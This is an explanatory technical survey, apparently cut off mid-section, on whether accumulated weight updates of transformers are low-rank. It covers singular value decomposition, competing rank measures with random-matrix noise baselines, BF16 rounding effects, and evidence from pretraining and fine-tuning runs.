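# Are the accumulated weight updates of transformers low-rank? Evidence from pretraining and fine-tuning under SGD and Adam

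## What is a cumulative weight update, and what does it mean for one to be low-rank?

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer turns each token of a text (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of similar layers. Most of the arithmetic in a layer is multiplying vectors by matrices. The entries of these matrices are the model's weights, and training changes them in many small steps until the network predicts text well. The sum of all these changes to a matrix is its cumulative weight update.

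Many researchers suspect that, over the whole of training, a matrix with a million entries effectively changes along only a handful of directions. If so, one could store the result of training, and perhaps do the training itself, with far fewer numbers. The evidence is mixed, partly because the same update looks simple by one measure and complicated by another, and partly because "low-rank" can refer to several claims that can be true or false independently.

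### The matrices in a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, and later models keep most of its original design. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

Attention has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices turn each token's vector into a query and a key, and the dot product of one token's query with another token's key sets how much information flows between them. The value matrix produces that information, and the output matrix maps the result back to the model's usual vector size. The feed-forward part has two matrices, one that widens the vector and one that narrows it, with a simple nonlinear function in between. In the original transformer, the vectors had 512 entries and the feed-forward part widened them to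 2,048.

That model also had eight attention heads, each with its own 512-by-64 query, key and value matrices. Researchers usually join the eight matrices of each type side by side into one 512-by-512 matrix. This affects the possible rank, because a 512-by-64 matrix cannot have a rank above 64. Recent models add a third feed-forward matrix, the gate. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, counts seven matrices per layer, or 168 in total for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model.

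### What one training step does

Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the model predicts badly. At each step the computer draws a small batch of text and computes the gradient g, a matrix of the same shape as W whose entries give the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight grew. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then takes a step the other way:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t$$

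The learning rate η sets the length of the step. SGD with momentum replaces the current gradient by a running sum:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + \eta\, g_t, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - m_t$$

The factor β, slightly below one, makes old gradients fade gradually, so directions that recur from batch to batch build up while random ones partly cancel.

Most language models train with AdamW, a variant of the optimiser from *Adam* (2014). It keeps two running averages:

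$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad s_t = \beta_2 s_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat s_t} + \epsilon} - \eta\lambda\, W_{t-1}$$

Here m averages recent gradients, as momentum does, and s averages their squares, entry by entry. The hats mark division by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ, which corrects for both averages starting at zero. Dividing by the square root of s gives each weight its own step size, so a weight with small but steady gradients moves about as fast as one with large gradients. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, shrinks every weight by the same small proportion at each step.

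Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, put the weight decay term, which pulls weights towards zero, outside Adam's division. Earlier implementations usually added this term to the gradient, so the division weakened the decay for weights with a history of large gradients. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical value of the decay coefficient λ for language models.

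### Adding up the steps

Write W₀ for a matrix at the start of training and W_T for the same matrix after T steps. The cumulative weight update is

$$\Delta W = W_T - W_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (W_t - W_{t-1})$$

The two expressions agree because every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. The phrase "cumulative weight updates" comes from *InRank* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which uses d for the total and Δw for a single step. Earlier proofs that gradient descent increases rank gradually required initial weights infinitesimally close to zero, which no practical network has. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the initial weights so that they could prove a similar result for ordinary starting sizes, in a simplified linear network.

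*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) calls this quantity the "accumulated gradient update", and *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) calls it the "cumulative gradient". These names fit SGD, where ΔW is a weighted sum of gradients, but they describe AdamW poorly because its entry-by-entry division and weight decay both add components to ΔW that were not in any gradient.

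The starting matrix W₀ depends on the kind of training. In pretraining, W₀ is random. In fine-tuning, the further training of a model that already works, W₀ is the pretrained matrix. It is easy to choose the wrong W₀. Altaf compared a released fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, with the main release of its supposed base model. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights was 0.00, so they did not share even a random start. Their difference still looked like a normal fine-tuning update on a standard rank measure.

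The number format used to store the weights can also distort the measured update. Altaf's first runs used a 16-bit format, which rounded away any change smaller than its resolution, so between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed. The measured update in those runs was an artefact of this rounding.

Some well-known results also concern a slightly different quantity. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin et al., 2023) tracks the change in the product of a head's key and query matrices, rather than in either matrix alone.

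### Splitting a matrix into directions

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can send its inputs. The tool for finding those directions is the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$X = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each piece has rank one. It takes the component of an input vector along the input direction v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and returns the result along the output direction u. The v's are all at right angles to each other, and so are the u's. By convention, the pieces come in order from largest σ to smallest.

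A small case shows the whole procedure. Take

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the second matrix by the vector (1, 1) gives 45 times that vector, and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives 5 times that vector. These two are therefore the input directions, up to length, and the singular values are √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24. Applying X itself to them gives (3, 9) and (3, −1), the output directions. With the lengths put right, the decomposition is

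$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

In each piece on the right, one row is a multiple of the other, which is what rank one looks like.

The energy of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, here 9 + 0 + 16 + 25 = 50. This always equals the sum of the squared singular values, here 45 + 5, so the strongest piece holds 90% of the energy of X. Keeping only that piece leaves an error with energy 5, and no other rank-one matrix comes closer. In general, the best rank-r approximation of a matrix keeps its r strongest pieces, and the energy of the error is the sum of the squared singular values of the dropped pieces. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) states this theorem, which goes back to Schmidt in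 1907 and to Eckart and Young in 1936.

X has an exact rank of two because both singular values are above zero, but a rank-one matrix captures most of it. Exact rank is almost useless for real updates, because the slightest random disturbance makes every singular value nonzero. Altaf notes that fine-tuning updates all have full exact rank, with a head of a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. When researchers call an update low-rank, they mean that it is approximately low-rank, either because the head holds a large share of the energy or because the tail does not matter for what the model does. Published measures differ on how large that share must be and how to count rank.

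Low-rank matrices are attractive because they take fewer numbers to store. A 512 by 2,048 feed-forward matrix has 1,048,576 entries. A rank-eight matrix of the same shape can be stored as eight input directions and eight output directions, which take 20,480 numbers, or about 2% as many.

### A full-rank matrix can have a low-rank update

Suppose the matrix X above is the end of a training run, and the run began at an arbitrary start:

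$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_T = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both W₀ and W_T have rank two, but the second row of ΔW is twice the first, so ΔW has rank one. Likewise, a random 512-by-512 initial matrix has rank 512, and adding a rank-one update almost never lowers that, so the trained matrix almost always has full rank even though the update has rank one. Boix-Adserà and colleagues make this point when discussing an earlier report that trained transformer weights are not low-rank, which is compatible with their own finding that the change in the weights is low-rank.

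Weight decay can have the opposite effect, making a low-rank update look full-rank. With a constant learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, each AdamW step first multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, so after T steps a fraction c = (1 − ηλ)ᵀ of the initial weights W₀ remains. ΔW then contains the term −(1 − c)W₀ as well as the gradient contributions. Zhao and colleagues trained their smallest GPT-2 model with a learning rate of 0.0006 and λ = 0.1. Ten thousand steps at that rate would reduce c to about 0.55, so ΔW would include −0.45W₀. Because W₀ is random, such an update has full rank by strict count, even if the gradient contributions were concentrated in a few directions. In a short fine-tuning run with a small learning rate, c stays close to one and the W₀ term nearly vanishes.

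LoRA (low-rank adaptation) forces the update to be low-rank. It freezes the pretrained matrix W₀ and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA serves as ΔW and cannot have a rank above their shared inner dimension r. Hu and colleagues found that an r of one or two was enough to adapt GPT-3, whose weight matrices can have a rank as high as 12,288.

### Three claims under one name

The example above illustrates the claim that a few singular directions dominate each matrix's ΔW. People often confuse this claim with two others.

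One of these concerns the path of training. If all of a model's weights are flattened into one long vector, each saved checkpoint is a point in a space with millions of dimensions. The claim is that the points from one run lie close to a line, a plane or some other low-dimensional subspace. Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, tests this by subtracting the starting weights from each of 51 checkpoints, stacking the differences as rows, and taking the singular value decomposition of the resulting matrix. Using the same decomposition as before probably causes much of the confusion, but here each direction is a coordinated change to every weight matrix at once.

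The dimension of the path a weight matrix follows during training does not determine the rank of ΔW. If the matrix moves from W₀ in a straight line along a full-rank matrix R, the path is one-dimensional, but ΔW has full rank everywhere after W₀. If ΔW is instead always uvᵀ, with u fixed and v varying across all 512 input dimensions, every checkpoint is a rank-one change from W₀, but the path spans 512 dimensions.

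Training can come close to the straight-line case. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers of 315,000 to 2.2 million weights on three kinds of arithmetic modulo 97. In all 15 combinations of model size and weight decay, two to six path directions were enough to rebuild a model with over 95% of the final accuracy. Yet capturing 90% of the energy of ΔW took 44% to 52% of the singular directions in the average matrix. Weight decay must account for some of this spread. The smallest model took about 157,000 steps to learn the tasks at λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001. Over that many steps, decay shrinks the random initial weights W₀ to less than a millionth of their original size, so ΔW contains practically all of −W₀. How much this raises the number of directions needed depends on the size of the learned weights relative to the random ones.

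The remaining claim is about how many dimensions training needs, rather than how many it uses when unconstrained. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) restricts training to a random subspace. The weights can move only along d fixed random directions, so the optimiser adjusts d numbers instead of millions. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which the network still reaches a set share of its normal performance. A network can have a low intrinsic dimension even if its unconstrained training moves in many directions. A small d also doesn't limit the rank of ΔW. When d is one, ΔW is a multiple of a random matrix, which has full rank.

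Researchers move easily between these claims. Zhao and colleagues describe the random-subspace work as drawing on the low rank of cumulative weight updates, although that procedure constrains the weight vector as a whole and does not limit the rank of any matrix. Hu and colleagues go from the finding that pretrained models have a low intrinsic dimension to the idea that their updates have a low "intrinsic rank". They correctly call that step a hypothesis, since it does not follow from the finding. Even a rank-one update to a GPT-3 matrix of 12,288 by 12,288 has 24,576 adjustable numbers.

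## How is the rank of an update measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Real updates almost always have full exact rank, so researchers instead use measures that summarize all the singular values in one number. These measures differ mainly in how heavily they count the largest singular values. As a result, the same update can look nearly full-rank in one paper and very low-rank in another.

An invented update shows how large the disagreement can be. It is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with ten singular values of 10 and 990 singular values of 1. Its energy is 10 × 10² + 990 × 1² = 1,990. The formulas use two kinds of share:

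$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Here p is a direction's share of the energy (the sum of the squared singular values), and q is its share of the sum of the singular values. A strong direction always has a larger p than q, because squaring gives large values more weight.

### Counting directions

The threshold count is the number of singular values that reach a set fraction τ of the strongest one:

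$$N_\tau = \#\{\, i : \sigma_i \ge \tau\, \sigma_1 \,\}$$

Altaf sets τ to 0.01, which makes the cutoff for the invented update 0.1, so all 1,000 directions pass. The count stays at 1,000 for every τ up to 0.1 and drops to ten just above that.

Mathematical software uses a similar measure, the numerical rank, with a far lower cutoff. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) gives Matlab's default cutoff as the longer side of the matrix times the gap between σ₁ and the next larger number that the computer can represent. In 32-bit arithmetic, the cutoff for the invented update would be about 0.001, or one ten-thousandth of the largest singular value. That removes arithmetic error but very little of the noise in a trained matrix, so a numerical rank near the maximum gives almost no information about how concentrated an update is.

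The explained-variance ratio adds up energy instead. The energy rank comes from the same running total, as the point where it first reaches a chosen share θ:

$$\mathrm{EVR}(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i, \qquad k_\theta = \min\{\, k : \mathrm{EVR}(k) \ge \theta \,\}$$

For the invented update, EVR(10) is 1,000 / 1,990, or 50%. Capturing 90% of the energy requires a running total of 1,791. The ten strong directions supply 1,000, and the remaining 791 must come from weak directions that hold 1 each, so k90 is 801. By the same arithmetic, k99 is 981 and k50 is 10, so the choice of θ decides whether this update looks rank-ten or nearly full-rank. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026), which applies the energy rank to simulated networks, calls any choice of θ arbitrary and also reports two threshold-free measures.

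### Weighing directions

The entropy effective rank is one of these threshold-free measures:

$$\mathrm{eRank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big)$$

Entropy is high when the shares are even and low when a few dominate. Its exponential can be read as a number of directions, because a matrix whose k nonzero singular values are equal gets exactly k. The singular values of the invented update add up to 1,090, so its entropy is ln 1,090 − (100/1,090) ln 10 ≈ 6.78, and its effective rank is about 882. The effective rank is so high because the ten strong directions, which hold half the energy, make up only 9% of the sum of the singular values.

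Some researchers put the energy shares p into the same formula. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to look for early signs of faults in training. It gives the invented update a rank of about 197 instead of 882. Two papers may therefore report "effective ranks" for the same matrix that differ by a factor of four, so a reader has to check whether the formula squares the singular values.

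The participation ratio squares the energy shares:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

For the invented update, this is 1,990² / (10 × 100² + 990) ≈ 39. The 10 strong directions supply 99% of the denominator, so the 990 weak ones affect the result almost entirely through the total energy, which is squared in the numerator.

Stable rank uses only the total energy and the strongest direction:

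$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{1}{p_1}$$

The invented update has a stable rank of 1,990 / 100, or about 20. Ipsen and Saibaba show that stable rank lies between one and the exact rank, and that small changes to the matrix barely affect it. In one of their examples, each singular value is half the previous one, so the matrix has full rank at any size but a stable rank of at most 4/3.

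This robustness comes with a large loss of information. Huang and colleagues point out that stable rank does not show how the energy outside the strongest direction is spread. The invented update has a stable rank of 20, and so does a matrix with twenty equal nonzero singular values and no others. Keeping twenty directions would reproduce that matrix perfectly but lose 49% of the update's energy. Stable rank therefore does not determine how many directions an engineer should store.

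Deleting a column from a matrix can also raise its stable rank, and adding one can lower it, neither of which is possible with exact rank. Ipsen and Saibaba give the example of an identity matrix with its last diagonal entry enlarged, where deleting the column with that entry raises the stable rank. This matters for attention, where researchers may measure each head separately or join the heads into one matrix. One head with an unusually strong update can lower the stable rank of the joined matrix, even if the updates of the other heads are spread out.

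### The Rényi family

The exact rank, the participation ratio and the stable rank all come from one formula, the exponential of the Rényi entropy of the energy shares:

$$R_\alpha = \Big(\sum_i p_i^\alpha\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The order α sets how much weight the strong directions get. At α = 0 every nonzero share becomes 1, so the formula counts the nonzero directions; the threshold count is this measure with a cutoff added. At α = 2 the formula gives the participation ratio. As α goes to infinity, the largest share, p₁, dominates the sum and the formula approaches 1/p₁, the stable rank. The exponent is undefined at α = 1, but as α approaches 1 the formula approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy of p, which Huang and colleagues use. For the invented update, the orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity give 1,000, 197, 39 and 20.

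The entropy effective rank with unsquared shares belongs to a parallel family, which uses q in place of p. Thépaut and Verzelen (2021) describe both families in *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix*. Every measure in the two families equals the true rank when all nonzero singular values are equal, and a lower order gives small singular values more influence. The energy rank belongs to neither family, because it counts the directions needed to reach a fixed share of the energy.

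For any fixed matrix, R never increases as α increases. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) gives one example: a participation ratio never exceeds the exponential of the entropy of the same shares. An update having a lower stable rank than participation ratio is therefore unsurprising, since the same is true of random matrices.

Thépaut and Verzelen also give a statistical reason to prefer some orders. They study how to estimate a matrix's effective rank when the matrix is observed only with added random noise, which is a fair description of an update that contains training noise. Sums of even powers of the singular values are much easier to recover from such data than other sums. The participation ratio needs only sums of squares and fourth powers, so it is among the easier measures to estimate. The entropy effective rank is harder to estimate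 because it depends heavily on the many small singular values, which noise distorts most.

### InRank's explained ratio

InRank, the training method of Zhao and colleagues, uses a measure with a confusingly similar name. InRank stores the update as a product of two thin matrices and widens them during training whenever the "explained ratio" falls below a threshold. The ratio compares variances of singular values:

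$$g(r, b) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{var}(\sigma_{r+1}, \dots, \sigma_{r+b})}{\mathrm{var}(\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{r+b})}$$

Here r is the current rank and b is a buffer of extra directions. Zhao and colleagues set b to 100 and the threshold to 0.9.

For the invented update at rank nine, the buffer contains one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1. The ratio is 0.88, so InRank would add a direction. At rank ten, the buffer contains a hundred singular values of 1. Their variance is zero, so the ratio is exactly 1. This would mean that rank ten explains the whole update, although those ten directions hold only half the energy.

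Variance measures how far numbers lie from their average rather than from zero, so a tail of equal singular values has zero variance however much energy it holds. If the 990 weak singular values were 5 instead of 1, the top ten directions would hold under 4% of the energy, but the ratio at rank ten would still be 1.

The formula also leaves out everything beyond the buffer, which in the invented update is 890 directions with 45% of the energy. InRank's thin matrices have only r + b directions, so the ratio cannot reveal how much energy an unrestricted update would have put elsewhere. A ratio of 0.9 is therefore a rule for when to stop adding directions, not evidence that the chosen rank holds 90% of the energy. When Zhao and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, the average rank that InRank chose for the smallest GPT-2 model rose from 152 to 254, out of a possible 768. Whether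 such a rank is enough depends on how well the model then predicts text.

### The noise baseline

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. A random 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a stable rank of about 250, so a stable rank of 200 for an update of that shape is not especially low.

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the singular values of a large random matrix. Suppose the matrix has m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n, and its entries are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, give the density of its singular values ν as

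$$P(\nu) = \frac{n/m}{\pi\, \tilde s^2\, \nu} \sqrt{(\nu_+^2 - \nu^2)(\nu^2 - \nu_-^2)}, \qquad \nu_\pm = \tilde s\,\big(1 \pm \sqrt{m/n}\big), \quad \tilde s = s\sqrt{n}$$

between the edges ν₋ and ν₊, and zero outside them. Individual entries are random, but in a large matrix the overall spread of singular values hardly varies from one draw to the next.

The baseline for stable rank follows from the upper edge. The expected energy is mns², and the strongest singular value is close to s(√m + √n). Dividing the first by the square of the second gives

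$$\mathrm{sr}_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{mn}{(\sqrt m + \sqrt n)^2}$$

For a square matrix, the formula gives pure noise a stable rank of n/4, a quarter of full rank. For narrow matrices, the baseline is a larger fraction of full rank. Altaf tested the formula on noise made by subtracting one random initialisation of Qwen2.5-0.5B from another. For the 896 by 896 query matrices, the formula predicts 0.250 of full rank, and the measured value was 0.252. For the 128 by 896 key matrices, it predicts 0.527, and the measured value was 0.536. A stable rank of 0.25 of full rank would therefore be ordinary noise in a query matrix but strong concentration in a key matrix. The baseline for a whole-model average must include these shapes in the same proportions as the average does.

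The same law gives a baseline for every other measure. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, the comparison with the invented update is:

| Measure | Invented update | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count (τ = 0.01) | 1,000 | about 987 |
| k99 | 981 | about 771 |
| Entropy effective rank (shares q) | 882 | about 805 |
| k90 | 801 | about 510 |
| Entropy effective rank (energy shares p) | 197 | about 607 |
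| Participation ratio | 39 | about 500 |
| Stable rank | 20 | about 250 |
| Energy in the top ten directions | 50% | about 4% |

The invented update is far more concentrated than noise by the measures in the lower half of the table, but less concentrated by those in the upper half because its tail is flat. The singular values of a square random matrix run from almost zero up to the edge, so many of its directions hold almost no energy and don't count toward k90. The 990 weak directions of the invented update all hold the same amount of energy, so all but a fifth of them count toward k90.

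The tails of real updates slope downwards. Altaf found that every measure was lower for fine-tuning updates than for noise, but by very different amounts, such as 2% for the threshold count and 78% for stable rank in one typical case. Altaf therefore reports the gap, which is one minus the ratio of the update's value to the noise value. Gaps are easy to compare between updates under the same measure, but less easy to compare between measures, because each measure has a different ceiling.

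The edge can also be used to count strong directions without an arbitrary cutoff. A random matrix with the same energy as the invented update would have its edge at about 2.8. Ten of the update's singular values lie far above that and the other 990 lie below it, so the count recovers the ten strong directions. It does not show whether the other 990 carry anything useful.

Researchers have mostly applied the law to weights rather than updates. Staats and colleagues treated departures from it as signs of learning in three pretrained models, and the 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter* calls random matrix theory a "zero information hypothesis". They found departures among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. Energy-based measures would miss any structure among the smallest singular values of an update, because those values hold almost no energy.

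A random matrix is also a weak baseline for showing that an update is low-rank. It matches what training would produce if each step added independent noise of equal size to every entry. Real gradient noise is larger in some rows and columns than in others, and this alone lowers the stable rank. Altaf therefore adds two stricter baselines: the pretrained weights, whose stable rank is also well below that of a random matrix, and fine-tuning runs on other kinds of text. In pretraining with weight decay, however, ΔW does contain a random matrix, the part of W₀ removed by decay, so the tail of its spectrum may follow the random-matrix law closely.

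The baseline applies to the update of one matrix. The path through weight space needs a different baseline, because even a random walk can look low-dimensional.

### Rounding can erase an update or add to its rank

Many models use BF16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. The smallest change that BF16 can register in a weight w is roughly |w|/256, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.000003, common in reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good answers), Adam moves a weight by about that much per step. If a program keeps only the BF16 copy, rounding erases every such step. Most training programs therefore keep a 32-bit master copy, in which small steps add up until the BF16 copy changes.

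Even with a master copy, nearby checkpoints can look almost identical. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights with reinforcement learning and compared the BF16 copies before and after each step. About 99% of the weights stayed the same because of rounding, although about 99% received a nonzero gradient. The difference between two BF16 checkpoints a few steps apart is therefore a very incomplete record of the optimiser's updates.

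More weights change over a whole run, but published figures for the share of unchanged weights should still be read with caution. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) tests for unchanged weights in a way that accounts for the spacing of BF16 numbers. It finds a smaller share of unchanged weights in recent models than earlier reports did, and calls for new measurements.

Rounding can affect the training as well as the measurement. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning at a learning rate of 0.000001 needed more steps in BF16 than in FP16, a 16-bit format with more significant digits. It attributes the delay partly to weights that stay unchanged for several steps. It proposes rounding up or down at random, with odds that depend on the master copy, so that on average the BF16 weights follow even tiny changes.

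Storage in BF16 can also raise the apparent rank, especially when rank is measured by counting singular values above a threshold. Each released checkpoint has its own rounding errors, and subtracting one checkpoint from another leaves these errors in ΔW as a small, nearly random matrix of full rank. Suppose the true update has ten singular values of 10 and no others, and rounding adds noise whose largest singular value is 0.5. The threshold count at τ = 0.01 then rises from 10 to about 750, while the stable rank rises only from 10 to 10.6 and k90 stays at 10.

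Altaf measured how much of a released update is more than rounding error by simulating the rounding errors and using their largest singular value as a floor. Rounding alone cannot produce a direction with a larger singular value. In nine of the twelve checkpoint pairs Altaf tested, at least 91% of the directions were above this floor.

 

The exceptions were Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 78%, and the last two training stages of OLMo 2 1B, whose updates were under half a percent of the size of the weights. In those two stages, only 13% and 3% of the directions lay above the floor, and 39% and 52% of the entries of ΔW were exactly zero. Counting exact zeros is therefore a quick first check.

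### Subtracting the wrong parent

Rank measures also don't show whether the two checkpoints are related. The fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B model, for example, is unrelated to the main release of its supposed base. Altaf found that its true parent was the final checkpoint of the last of three intermediate training runs, which the developers had published only as a side branch. That checkpoint's cosine similarity with the fine-tuned model is 0.995.

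The false update's stable rank was 0.077 of the maximum, and the true update's was 0.080. Noise would give 0.336, so both look like normal, concentrated updates. One likely reason is that trained weights are also concentrated, and subtracting one such matrix from another preserves much of that structure.

Checking the size of the update would have revealed the error. When two sets of weights have a cosine similarity of zero, their difference is larger than either of them, whereas the true update was 9.8% of the size of the weights. None of the rank measures here could reveal this, because they do not change when the whole matrix is scaled. Cosine similarity takes seconds to compute, but a low value does not always indicate an error. Models that had much more training on code or mathematics had similarities of only 0.20 to 0.60 with their true parents.

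### Why the rank of W says little about ΔW

Some studies avoid subtraction and compare the rank of the full weight matrix before and after training. Weyl's inequality limits what this can show:

$$|\sigma_i(W_0 + \Delta W) - \sigma_i(W_0)| \le \sigma_1(\Delta W)$$

Adding an update ΔW to the initial weights W₀ changes each singular value by at most the largest singular value of ΔW. If the largest singular value is 100 for W₀ and 2 for ΔW, then the largest singular value of the trained matrix W is between 98 and 102, whatever the rank of ΔW. Small singular values can change by a larger fraction of their size, so this bound alone does not determine how much a rank measure of W can change.

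Altaf tested this on seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Wu and colleagues (2025) had argued that instruction tuning is superficial, partly because it barely changes the entropy effective rank of W. Altaf confirmed that the change was tiny, but found that random updates of the same size also changed the effective rank by at most 0.5%. In Qwen3-0.6B, the random update reduced the base model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The real update changed the effective rank by only 0.13% and produced a working assistant. An update can therefore leave the effective rank of W nearly constant whether it is harmless, useful or ruinous.

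Huang and colleagues also found, during pretraining, that the stable rank of the full weights can barely change while the stable rank of recent updates falls sharply. They compared a healthy run of a language model with 8 billion weights to a run in which they deliberately degraded the arithmetic in the attention layers. After 15,000 steps, the stable rank of the change over the latest 500 steps was 51% of its value in the healthy run, while the stable rank of the full attention weights was still at 96%. The loss began to rise only at about step 19,000.

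## Does pretraining from scratch change the weights in only a few directions?

Few researchers have measured the cumulative update of a transformer trained from a random start, and those who have mostly used small models. A few strong directions emerge in their runs, but how much the rest of the weight matrix changes depends on the layer, the measure and the weight decay.

### Subtracting the random start

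The table lists the runs with the clearest settings. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into patches and treats them as tokens. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are collections of labelled pictures with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, and WikiText-103 is a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Source | Model and data | Optimiser (learning rate) | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boix-Adserà and colleagues | 6-layer ViT, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 500 passes over the data | Adam (0.0001) and SGD (0.3) | Change in each head's key–query and value–output products |
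| Boix-Adserà and colleagues | ViT-B/16, ImageNet, 360 passes | Adam (0.003) | The same products |
| Boix-Adserà and colleagues | GPT-2, WikiText-103, 3 passes | Adam (0.0003) | The same products |
| Balzano and colleagues | ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | Adam (0.00001) | Change in the second-to-last weight matrix |

Boix-Adserà and colleagues used initial weights of ordinary size and no weight decay. In all their runs, the stable rank of the weight change rose gradually during training but stayed small. It rose more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. When they shrank the initial weights of a CIFAR-10 model, the changes in its heads had even lower stable rank after training.

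They compare these changes with the spectrum at initialisation, but a noise baseline would be stricter. Each head in the CIFAR models has 512-by-128 query and key matrices, so their product has a rank of at most 128. The change in the product is the difference of two such matrices, so its rank is at most 256 out of 512. If training only added small, independent random numbers to every query and key weight, the change in the product would have a stable rank of about 58, according to random-matrix theory. For ViT-B/16, whose heads are 64 wide in a model 768 wide, it would be about 49. A stable rank of 40 would therefore be close to noise, while a stable rank of 5 would be strong concentration.

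A concentrated change in a product is also weak evidence about the two matrices being multiplied, because multiplication exaggerates differences between singular values. The invented update from the previous section has ten singular values of 10 and 990 of 1. Multiplying it by a matrix with the same singular values and matching directions gives a product with ten singular values of 100 and 990 of 1. The product's stable rank is 10 instead of 20, and its k90 is 10 instead of 801. The directions of real query and key matrices match less closely, but multiplying them probably still exaggerates the differences somewhat.

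Zhao and colleagues looked at individual matrices and got more mixed results. In the feed-forward layers of their transformer, a few singular values of ΔW grew and the rest stayed near zero. In the attention layers, all the singular values rose above zero. This is compatible with the results for products, because a matrix can have a few large singular values and many others that have each grown a little, and the small ones would hardly affect its stable rank.

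Zhao and colleagues suggest that attention hides the low-rank pattern because its nonlinear function is more complex than a feed-forward layer's, and that adding layers would bring the pattern back. Their evidence about depth comes from GRUs and LSTMs, older networks that read text one token at a time. The pattern was unclear in a two-layer GRU and clear in a four-layer one, but the deeper network predicted unseen data worse. When they restored its performance with a lower learning rate or a larger batch, the pattern faded again. Since the clear low-rank pattern appeared here in a poorly tuned run, it may not be a sign of good learning.

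The ViT-B spectrum from Balzano and colleagues is the clearest example of low-rank change. Only a small portion of the singular values of ΔW grew, while the others stayed small and nearly constant throughout training. But the spectrum comes from a single matrix near the output of a model that classifies images into ten categories. The loss reaches the last layers only through ten class scores, so at any one step the gradient can push the output of those layers in only about ten directions. A language model scores tens of thousands of possible tokens, so it has no such bottleneck. Rank grew more slowly on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, which fits this explanation, although those two runs also differed in model size and learning rate.

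### Language models between checkpoints

Measurements on larger language models mostly compare two checkpoints from the middle of training. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 60, 130 and 350 million weights on C4, a large collection of web text. The models use the design of LLaMA, Meta's family of open language models. The study is about methods that train with low-rank restrictions, but it includes an unrestricted model at each size for comparison.

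They applied four measures to the change between consecutive checkpoints: the entropy effective rank, the stable rank, the number of singular values above 0.1, and the spectral gap. The spectral gap is the relative distance between the two strongest singular values:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\sigma_1 - \sigma_2}{\sigma_1}$$

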